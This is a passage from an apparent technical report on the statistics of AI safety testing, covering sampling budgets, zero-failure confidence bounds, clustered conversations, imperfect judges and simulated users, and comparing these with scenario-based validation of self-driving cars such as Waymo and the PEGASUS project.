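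A tester can also replace the pilot with a cheaper model. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had a smaller model answer every question ten times, then used how much its answers varied to group the questions and set the sample sizes. The method reduced squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling, and saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget. It adds an offset of 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation so that no group ends up with almost no tests. Since the standard deviation of a yes-or-no result can't exceed 0.5, no group gets more than 1.67 times as many tests per question as another, so the gains come from fairly mild adjustments. The benchmarks measured accuracy, and a small model's uncertainty about answers may be a poor guide to which users a large model will harm.

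### Estimating every group or hunting for the worst one

Computer scientists call choosing which group of users to test next a *bandit problem*, because it resembles a gambler's choice of which slot machine to play next. Rules for making this choice are designed for different goals, and a tester who picks a rule designed for the wrong goal can waste most of the budget.

In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) minimize the largest error so that every estimate is good. If the variances are known, each new test goes to the item with the highest variance divided by its number of tests so far, which leads to the split in the second row of the table of goals. If the variances are unknown, the program uses an upper confidence bound on each one, so it treats an item with few tests as uncertain rather than safe. They used this method to decide how many times a judge model should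 re-score each answer, and it matched the largest error of the closest practical alternative with about half as many scores.

Finding the group with the highest failure rate doesn't require accurate measurements of the safe groups. One method, *successive halving*, tests all the groups equally, drops the half with the lowest failure rates, and repeats with the rest. With 64 groups and 38,400 conversations split evenly over six rounds, each group gets 100 conversations in the first round, and the last two groups get 6,300 each in total. Equal allocation would give every group 600.

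Rare failures are a problem for this rule too. A group that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of showing no failures in its first 100 conversations, so the rule could drop the group the tester is looking for. The failure rate measured for the apparent worst group is also likely to be too high. If all 64 groups had a true failure rate of 1% and each had 600 conversations, the highest observed rate would typically be about 2%. The apparent worst group therefore needs fresh reruns, as do the results of an adaptive search.

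### More users or more conversations per user

So far each conversation has had its own user. But creating a user can cost much more than running one more conversation, especially if the user needs a long simulated history. Suppose a tester creates k users and runs m conversations with each. If creating a user costs c_u and a conversation costs c_c, then

total cost = k · (c_u + m · c_c),

variance = B/k + V/(k · m).

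B is the variance of the failure rate between users, and V is the average variance between conversations with the same user. More conversations per user reduce only the second term. For a fixed budget, the best number per user is

m = √[(c_u / c_c) · (V / B)].

For example, let a user cost one dollar and a conversation one cent. The average failure rate is 5%, with a standard deviation between users of 10 percentage points, so B is 0.01 and V is 0.0375. The formula gives m = √375, or about 19. With a budget of 1,000 dollars, the options look like this:

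| Conversations per user | Users | Total conversations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 990 | 0.69 points |
| 19 | 840 | 15,960 | 0.38 points |
| 200 | 333 | 66,600 | 0.55 points |

The last plan has four times as many conversations as the second but is less precise. If adding a user took only as much of the budget as adding a conversation, two conversations per user would be about right.

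A tester who treated the 15,960 conversations as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.17 points, less than half the true one. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, address a similar problem in benchmarks that reword each question several times by using a *clustered bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws whole questions at random, each with all its rewordings, and measures how much the average varies between draws. A safety tester can do the same by drawing whole users, each with all their conversations.

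Repeating some tests can narrow the confidence interval even when the estimate itself doesn't need the repeats. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, September 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of a task always agree, one run per task gives exactly the right score. But the evaluator can't know that they agree, so the confidence interval has to stay wide. Cheng and colleagues therefore use 1,100 runs, running each task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the pairs rarely disagree, the interval can be narrower. On average it was narrower than with random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, and the median reduction was 30.6%.

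This result covers only the score on those 880 tasks. If each task represented a simulated user, the interval would describe the planned conversations with those 880 users, and the tester would still have to add the uncertainty about other users.

### More turns per conversation

Longer conversations leave fewer turns for testing other users. With 95,000 turns, a tester can run 9,500 conversations of ten turns or 950 of 100 turns. The ten-turn conversations can't reveal a failure that happens at turn 60, no matter how many the tester runs. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that if every decisive event might come at the very end of a run, then in the worst case only the runs that the tester can finish within the budget count.

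A compromise is to start many conversations and continue only some of them. The results must then be weighted, as in importance sampling, so that a conversation that is continued with probability π and later fails counts as 1/π failures.

Suppose 1% of conversations fail in the first ten turns and another 2.4% fail by turn 100. Suppose also that 10% of conversations show warning signs by turn ten, and that these account for just over 80% of the later failures. Each plan below uses about 95,000 turns.

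| Plan | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 950 conversations, all continued to turn 100 | 0.59 points |
| 5,000 conversations, a random tenth of them continued | 0.71 points |
| 5,000 conversations, continuing 40% of those with warning signs and 7% of the rest | 0.49 points |

Stopping conversations at random is worse than running fewer of them in full. Stopping early helps only if the first turns help predict what happens later. Even then, the tester has to continue some of the conversations that look safe so far, or the estimate will miss every failure that comes without warning.

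In 2026, Shai Feldman and Yaniv Romano published a method for dynamic budget allocation in multi-turn evaluation. It estimates how often an event occurs by deciding whether to continue each run, and it stays within the budget on average. The method grew out of work on single prompts in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2026), where Davidov, Feldman and colleagues study how many answers a model gives to a prompt before one is unsafe. When a model rarely gives unsafe answers, that number can exceed any practical budget. If the tester sets stopping points without regard to the prompt, few runs last long enough to be informative and their weights become very large, so Davidov and colleagues set the stopping point according to the prompt.

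*How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, a follow-up by Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (November 2026), applies the idea to tasks that arrive one at a time. The program predicts an upper limit on the number of steps an agent will need, then decides at random whether to run the agent up to that limit. If it skips the run, it uses a predicted probability that the limit was too low in place of the missing result, and it corrects for these predictions in the runs it does observe. The feedback is then right on average even if the predictions are poor, though poor predictions make it noisier. Maor Lotan and colleagues tested this on programming, document search and instruction following, so nobody yet knows how well it would predict which conversations will end in harm.

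A single test can exceed a budget that is met only on average. Cheng and colleagues guarantee that the total stays within the limit by setting aside enough to finish every selected run at its maximum length. This suits a tester with a fixed grant. A company that tests every week can budget for the average, since savings in some weeks can offset overruns in others.

### Looking at the results before the end

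An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate if testers look once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If they check results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear, each extra look is another chance to miss. With ten evenly spaced looks, at least one interval misses about 19% of the time, and with 100 looks, about 37%. A developer who stops at the first interval wholly below the true rate would publish a falsely low range about 10% of the time with ten looks, instead of the 2.5% expected with one.

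A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The tester can therefore check the interval after every conversation and stop for any reason. A tester can build one by extending the betting game that Li, Hays and colleagues used for unseen types of failure, so that a separate player bets against each possible failure rate. The interval contains all the rates whose players have never reached 20 dollars, and the player betting against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that amount.

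For bell-shaped data, a common type of confidence sequence, tuned to work best at 10,000 conversations, gives an interval about 55% wider at that point than an ordinary interval. Matching the ordinary interval's width would take about 2.4 times as many conversations. The confidence sequence is 95% wider at 1,000 conversations and 66% wider at 100,000. It can still save money if the assistant is much safer or much more dangerous than the tester's limit, because the test can then end early.

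If a few looks at the results are enough, a tester can plan exactly five and use a 99% interval at each. The chance that any of the five intervals misses the true value is at most 5%, and each is only 31% wider than an ordinary 95% interval.

Confidence sequences also work well with adaptive allocation. The tester keeps a separate sequence for each group, and each stays valid however the program chooses which group to test next, provided it draws users at random within the group. With two groups, the tester uses 97.5% sequences so that both hold with at least 95% confidence. The average of the groups' upper limits, weighted by their shares of users, is then an upper limit on the overall failure rate. A group that the program has hardly tested keeps a high upper limit, so a pilot of 20 conversations with no failures doesn't count as a failure rate of zero in this calculation.

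## What a finite number of test users can prove

Twenty clean conversations rule out very little, since the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. The arithmetic is the same as in Wilks' formula. If an assistant fails with probability p in each of n independent tests, drawn at random from the reference population, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

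(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

When a series of tests produces no failures, the *upper confidence bound* at 95% confidence is the failure rate p at which that result would happen 5% of the time. At any higher failure rate, it would happen less often. After 300 tests with no failures, the bound is just under 1%, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight well-known test sets. Seven have enough prompts to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but none has enough to support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

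Doctors call the approximation the *rule of three*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had. A tester who wants 99% confidence can replace 0.05 with 0.01, which raises the bound to about 4.6/n.

The 95% describes the method, not the chance that this particular assistant's failure rate is below the bound. A small clean test is also weak evidence of a low failure rate. With 520 prompts, an assistant that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of a clean result, and one that fails half as often has a 77% chance.

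### When a few tests fail

If k of the n tests fail, the tester looks for the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur exactly 5% of the time:

Σ C(n,j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j) = 0.05, summed over j from 0 to k.

C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of n. The formula gives the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, published in 1934. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) writes the bound as a quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which a spreadsheet can calculate.

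| Failures | Bound after 300 tests | Tests needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

A tester who planned for 473 tests from the start can still claim a failure rate "below 1%" after a single failure. Software often reports a two-sided interval instead, which splits the 5% between the two ends. After 300 tests with no failures, the upper end of that interval is 1.2%.

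Many evaluations use a simpler interval, r ± 1.96 · √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed failure rate. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies using a bell curve for large samples. With no failures, r is zero and the interval has zero width, which suggests perfect certainty after even three tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how often such intervals contain the true score by simulating tests of 3 to 100 questions for models with true scores anywhere from 0 to 100%. Even with 100 questions, the "95%" intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

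This problem is much worse when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 users has a 37% chance of finding no failures, and whenever that happens, the interval excludes the true rate.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or an approximation called the Wilson interval, and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. In safety testing, though, underestimating the failure rate is usually worse than overestimating it, and the Wilson interval can underestimate it.

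After 300 tests with no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound on the failure rate is 0.89%. That is slightly too low, because an assistant that fails 0.9% of the time has a 6.6% chance of passing all 300 tests, which is more than the 5% a 95% bound should allow. A Bayesian calculation that treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand gives an upper bound of 0.99%, almost the same as the Clopper–Pearson bound.

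### A bound that sampling luck can't upset

All these bounds are wrong up to 5% of the time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) gives one that has no such chance of error. It is a lower bound on the probability that a single fixed prompt produces a harmful answer.

Their program explores the tree of possible answers word by word, reading the exact probability of each next word from the model. It starts with likely branches where the model's internal signals resemble those of harmful answers. When a partial answer already counts as harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. The total cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, because it includes only harmful answers the program has found.

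Nazeri and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4, and each experiment took about an hour on one H100 data-centre chip. The lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer were tiny; one of the highest was 1.3 in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers. A lower bound above zero disproves the claim that a model never gives a harmful answer to a given prompt, but it can't show that the model is safe.

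The upper bounds in these experiments were still calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method and ranged from about 4% to 28%, because the 1,000-token budget allowed as few as 11 complete answers. The certainty also depends on the judge. In several experiments the judge was a short list of forbidden words, which can flag an answer that mentions one of them in a warning. And the method needs the model's internal signals, so it is of little use to most outside testers.

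### What repeated conversations are worth

The formulas so far assume independent tests, but conversations with the same user tend to go well or badly together. The *intraclass correlation* ρ measures this as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between users. With m conversations per user, the variance of the estimated failure rate grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

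design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. If 100 users hold 10 conversations each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 conversations provide about as much information as 182 independent ones. Holding more conversations with the same users soon adds little, because each user can contribute the equivalent of at most 1/ρ independent conversations. In this example the limit is two per user, or 200 for all 100 users.

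Measured correlations vary widely. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), models answered 120 prompts 20 times each. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, the correlation within groups of related questions was about 0.9, so a group of 45 questions gave little more information than a single question. Simulated users who resemble one another also give less information than the same number of independent users.

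Kaur advises against putting the 182 into the zero-failure formula, which would give a bound of 1.6%, because the design effect describes variance and an effective sample size isn't a real count of tests. It is better to model how failure rates differ between users, but the bound then depends on the model. After 1,000 clean conversations, the bound is 1.0% if the rates follow a beta distribution with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.5% if a few users fail about half the time and the rest never do.

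After a clean test, the tester can't estimate ρ, since every conversation had the same result. It is safest to count users rather than conversations. None of the 100 users had a failure in ten conversations, so with 95% confidence at most 3% of all users would. The failure rate per conversation can't be higher than that share, so it is also at most 3%, whatever the correlation. Treating the 1,000 conversations as independent would have given a bound of 0.3%.

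Safety bounds for single answers weaken when extended to whole conversations. If each answer has at least a 99% chance of being safe, whatever came before, multiplying the probabilities guarantees only a 61% chance that a 50-answer conversation is safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves on this bound by grouping similar stages of a conversation. A tester can avoid the problem by sampling and judging whole conversations.

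Kaur describes a real case where the unit is unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses in 4 of 328 cases, but the company had sampled five responses per prompt. The failure rate per prompt is therefore between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. Nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per response, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

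### Hand-picked users

Suppose clinicians write 300 profiles and the assistant passes every test. The 1% bound doesn't apply to its real users, because the clinicians didn't draw the profiles at random from those users. If every failure happens to people the clinicians didn't think of, the assistant will pass every test however common those people are. Kaur argues more generally that without an assumption linking the test cases to real use, passing every test puts no limit on the real failure rate.

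Such gaps are easy to find. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to compare them with.

An adaptive search that sends 100 messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, counts as one trial, not 100. To get a second trial, the tester has to restart the whole search with nothing carried over.

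### Many groups and second chances

A tester who examines 20 groups of users gives the assistant 20 chances to look safe by luck. If every group has a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them passes 300 tests without a failure. For all 20 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the tester can divide the 5% by 20 and use 0.25% for each group:

1 − 0.0025^(1/300) = 2.0%.

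Zero failures in 300 tests per group thus support an upper bound of about 2% on each group's failure rate, instead of 1%. Restoring the 1% bound would take only about 600 clean tests per group. If the groups are equally large, the same 6,000 clean tests also support a much lower bound of 0.05% on the overall failure rate.

Choosing a result after seeing it has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of an assistant's instructions, each with a failure rate of 1%, and runs 300 tests on each. There is a 40% chance that at least one version has no failures, and the developer may then publish "below 1%" for that version alone. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* guards against this by using separate data for writing candidate instructions, for choosing and certifying one, and for the final evaluation. A developer who fixes the failures found in a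 test also needs new users for the retest, because the fixes may work only for the old ones.

Stopping a test when the results look favorable is another form of selection, and confidence sequences correct for it. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated testers who checked an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations.

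### Judges that make mistakes

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises doctors to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a study reports none. The same question applies to the judge that checks for failures in a safety test. If the judge catches a share c of all failures, the rate of caught failures is c · p, where p is the true failure rate, so the bound on p is the ordinary bound divided by c. If the judge misses 20% of failures, a bound of 1% becomes 1.25%.

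The tester also has to measure c. If the judge caught 80 of 100 failures that people had confirmed, the true share it catches could be as low as 71%, and allowing for both uncertainties raises the bound to 1.7%.

False alarms matter when the judge does flag something. If it wrongly flags a share f of safe conversations and flags a share r of all conversations, the corrected failure rate is

p = (r − f) / (c − f).

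With r at 3%, c at 80% and f at 2%, the failure rate is 1.3%. If f is actually 1%, the failure rate is 2.5%. When failures are rare, a small error in f changes the result a great deal. The false-alarm rate f can also be large. *AICompanionBench* (2026), which tests judges on conversations with AI companions, found rates from 3% to 90% depending on the judge.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction to set a pass mark. The method measures c and f on conversations that people have labelled, then limits how many conversations the judge may flag in a much larger test. Suppose a judge caught 80% of 100 known failures and wrongly flagged 1% of 1,000 safe conversations. Certifying a failure rate below 2% with 10,000 conversations would require the judge to flag fewer than about 2.0% of them, and certifying a rate below 0.1% would require it to flag fewer than about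 0.5%. Even a perfectly safe assistant would usually fail the second test, because the judge would wrongly flag about 1% of its conversations. The paper illustrates the method with a failure-rate limit of 25%, where false alarms matter much less.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and both of the judge's error rates together, using the human labels to keep the error rates within plausible ranges. The method reduced squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when it also grouped conversations by the judge's confidence.

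Both methods assume that c and f are the same in the labelled conversations as in the rest, or at least within each group, but they may differ. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found judges less reliable on financial advice than on violence. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which judges recognized 84–88% of the successes among the shortest runs but only 18–48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, and recognizing a success differs from catching a safety failure, but a tester shouldn't measure a judge on short conversations and then use it on long ones.

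A judge that raises no flags is the hardest case, because the correction formula then gives zero or less, whatever the true rate is. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a company's food-ordering assistant. Its automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge's notes often described such problems, but they had no effect because the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

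The best protection against the judge's errors is for people to read a random sample of the conversations, including those the judge passed. Ameur and colleagues combine such audits with predictions from the judge's verdicts. If people read a random tenth of the conversations, each correction they make counts ten times, so the estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor. In a simulated comparison of four agents, correcting every score with the same two error rates left errors of up to 24.5 percentage points, while random audits kept the bias below 0.3 points.

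However, the rule of three also applies to the audit. Suppose a judge flags none of 30,000 independent conversations, and people audit 300 of them and find no failures. If the tester knows nothing else about the judge, the failure rate could still be about 1%. A bound near 1 in 10,000 requires separate evidence that the judge catches most failures. Asking the same judge again adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

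### Simulated users and later versions

No formula corrects for simulated users who behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were the poorest stand-ins for speakers of African American and Indian English.

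A tester can at least state an assumption about how much more often real users meet failures than simulated ones. If it is at most three times as often, an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate for simulated users becomes 3% for real users. Only conversations with real people can show whether three is a reasonable figure.

A bound on the failure rate also applies only to the version tested, and a change to the memory system or the background instructions counts as a new version. After an update, the new failure rate is at most the old one plus the share of conversations that used to be safe and now fail. But showing that this share is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without a new failure, as many as a fresh test would need.

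### Time to the first failure

Instead of a rate, a tester can report how long an assistant is likely to go without failing. Davidov and colleagues predict, for each prompt, a number of answers L that the model will probably give before its first unsafe one. If T is the position of the first unsafe answer, the aim is

P(T ≥ L) ≥ 90% for a new prompt.

They first train a model to predict T, then check it on separate prompts and lower its predictions if too many are too high. The guarantee allows for a small error that depends on the number of prompts, and it holds even if the model predicts poorly. The answers to one prompt don't have to be independent, which would be useful for testing a user whose conversations share a memory. If the answers were independent and the failure rate was 0.1%, L would be about 105.

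The method was tested on 99,442 sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, wrote about 30 million continuations, and a classifier marked the toxic ones. The method stayed close to its 90% target at every budget tested, while a simpler way of allocating the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

The 90% is an average over all prompts, so it may not hold for the prompts with the highest L. For the same reason, a bound that holds for 90% of users could fail for nearly every user in a crisis. The method also assumes that the classifier's verdicts are correct and that new prompts come from the same source as the old ones.

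### Statements that the data support

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 simulated users at random from a published mix of profiles. Each holds ten conversations with one version of an assistant, and the judge flags nothing. Earlier checks showed that this judge flags at least 80% of users who meet a failure. The sample includes 300 teenagers, a group the tester had decided to report on in advance. The tester may make each of these statements with 95% confidence:

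1. "At most 1 in 800 simulated users from this mix would meet a failure in ten conversations with this version."
2. "Among the simulated teenagers in this mix, at most 1 in 80 would."
3. "If real users with the same mix of profiles meet failures at most three times as often as simulated ones, at most 1 in 260 of them would meet one in ten conversations."

The same data do not support these:

1. "Fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations fail." The 30,000 conversations came from only 3,000 users, and if failures cluster in a few people, the rate could be as high as 1 in 800.
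2. "At most 1 in 800 of our customers will meet a failure this year." The customers are real people, many of them will hold far more than ten conversations, and the company will probably update the assistant before the year is over.
3. "The assistant is safe for teenagers in a crisis." If they make up 0.2% of the mix, the sample contained about six, and the share who would meet a failure could be as high as 49%.

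## What scenario-based testing of self-driving cars teaches

Developers of self-driving cars faced the limits of failure-free test results about a decade ago. In the United States, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to that rate and found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

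Other questions require far more driving. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, developers need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving they are safer. If the cars are only 5% safer, they need 215 billion. The human death rate also changes during testing. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and has fallen since. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars, and would also need simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies.

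### What 271 million driverless miles establish

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the RAND figure. But that figure assumes no deaths, and at least one person has died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo and landed in the path of another car. Waymo may not have been to blame, but the calculation includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. After 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate. Waymo also says it has driven too few miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers.

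The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The results ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

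Part of the reduction in injuries may be because Waymos often drive empty, with nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that empty cars explained about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injured someone. The overall improvement still seems real, because Waymo says it counts injuries to anyone in the crash and reports that crashes in which an airbag deployed, which doesn't depend on having passengers, also fell by 82%.

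These results apply only to one company's cars on ordinary streets in five areas with little snow, and they combine many versions of the software. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, reports 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles for Tesla's robotaxis, which an outside estimate puts at nearly four times the human rate. Such estimates are rough, partly because companies report small bumps that most drivers wouldn't. The Chinese service Apollo Go has driven over 118 million driverless miles, but the government publishes no crash data, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate.

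A good average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the US road safety regulator reopened the matter in November 2026, after finding that most of the reported incidents had happened since the fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so counting crashes would not have revealed the problem.

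### From a road to a safety case

All of this evidence came after the cars were released. To assess cars before release, engineers test them in defined situations. An influential version of this method came from the German research project PEGASUS. According to Bosch's *PEGASUS-Schlussbericht*, the project used an automated motorway driver as its example.

The developer first states the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the car may drive, such as motorways in dry weather at up to 130 km/h. Engineers then describe *functional scenarios* in words, for instance "a slower car cuts in from the next lane". They turn each of these into a *logical scenario* by listing its parameters, such as the cars' speeds and the gap between them, and giving each parameter a range and, if possible, a distribution. Zlocki (2019) describes a PEGASUS database that takes these distributions from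 recorded traffic, test drives and accidents.

Choosing one value for each parameter gives a *concrete scenario* that a tester can run. Say the automated car is travelling at 110 km/h when another car enters its lane 12 metres ahead at 90 km/h. Without braking, the gap would close in 2.2 seconds, but braking gently (1.3 m/s²) straight away would avoid a crash. If the gap were 5 metres and the speed difference 40 km/h, the car would have to brake at over 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can manage even on a dry road. Engineers can therefore work out which crashes braking could have prevented.

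Testers can sample concrete scenarios at the rates they occur in traffic or search for dangerous ones. They can run these scenarios in simulation, on a test track or on real roads. Groh, Wagner and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a simulation as a whole. PEGASUS testers therefore run some scenarios both in simulation and on the road. Where the results match, they use the simulation to test variations of those scenarios.

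Testers estimate a car's overall crash rate by multiplying the chance of a crash in each scenario type by how often that type occurs, then adding the results. For example, if a car meets 1,000 close cut-ins per million miles and crashes in one of every 10,000 cut-ins, cut-ins add 0.1 crashes per million miles to the total. Results for user groups are combined the same way. The total leaves out crashes in any scenario type the testers didn't list.

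According to BSI's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, ISO 34502 gives guidance on scenario-based evaluation for limited-access highways only. The standard excludes misuse, cybersecurity and the way people interact with the car's controls. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that mistakes a white lorry for the sky. Most harmful chatbot answers are hazards of this kind, since the software is running normally when it produces them. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and the aim is for developers to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups.

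UL 4600 requires a *safety case*, a written argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It sets no mileage or pass mark. It also calls for indicators that would show after release if a claim was wrong. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and treats its crash statistics as a later check on that decision.

### Making simulated traffic more dangerous

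Ordinary simulated traffic is almost as uneventful as real traffic. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Shuo Feng and colleagues made it more dangerous while still estimating the true crash rate. The surrounding cars drive normally most of the time, but at critical moments one of them becomes more likely to do something risky, such as cutting in. Importance weights then correct the estimated crash rate for the added risk. Because the method changes behavior at only a few moments, the curse of horizon is less of a problem than in long conversations.

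The 2021 experiments took place in a motorway simulation. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues used only the safety-critical parts of the data to train the surrounding cars to choose the manoeuvres. They reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic. A speed-up of that size would reduce 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000.

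Another test used a real automated car on motorway and city test tracks, with simulated vehicles fed into the car's software. The trial showed that the method works with a physical car, but it couldn't show that the simulated drivers behave like real ones. If they don't, the weights will give a precise crash rate for traffic that differs from real traffic.

*Adaptive stress testing* aims instead to find the most likely way for a system to fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for a system that keeps aircraft from colliding, and later work applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. A program controls the disturbances, such as the pedestrian's movements and errors in the car's sensors. It earns a reward for causing a collision and loses points for unlikely disturbances, much like the search score that penalizes surprising messages. If a run ends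 without a collision, the program loses more points the farther the car was from hitting the pedestrian. This lets it measure progress toward a collision even if every run so far has been safe.

### Mapping the method to chatbots

| For cars | For chatbots | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Reference population and permitted uses | Users can raise any subject, and the assistant can't see who they are |
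| Scenario types | Kinds of conversation, such as a teenager refusing outside help | Some harmful kinds may be unknown |
| Parameter frequencies | Shares of users with each profile and history | Outsiders can't see most real histories |
| Riskier traffic with weights | Riskier simulated users with weights | Nobody has a validated model of how users behave over months |
| Distance from a collision | A judge's severity score | The search may exploit the judge's mistakes |
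| Test tracks | Conversations with real volunteers | Testers can't ethically put people in a crisis |
| Safety case | Safety case | Much of the evidence doesn't exist yet |

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that self-driving cars and language models both rely on statistical guesses and fail in ways that are hard to predict. Heidy Khlaaf, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), recommended operational design domains for AI systems in general. But she argued that general-purpose models have no defined domain, which makes it impossible to assess their risks as a whole. Her objection is strong against claims about a bare model but weaker against claims about a product, because a company can state that its homework helper is for pupils aged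 13 to 18 and test it with them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers can film traffic from a bridge or record it from a test car, but conversations with a chatbot are private, and the ones most useful for safety testing are often the most private. Physics also limits what another driver can do in the next two seconds, whereas a user's next message can be about anything. Testers can calculate whether braking would have prevented a crash, but they have no similar way to calculate which harms a better answer would have prevented.

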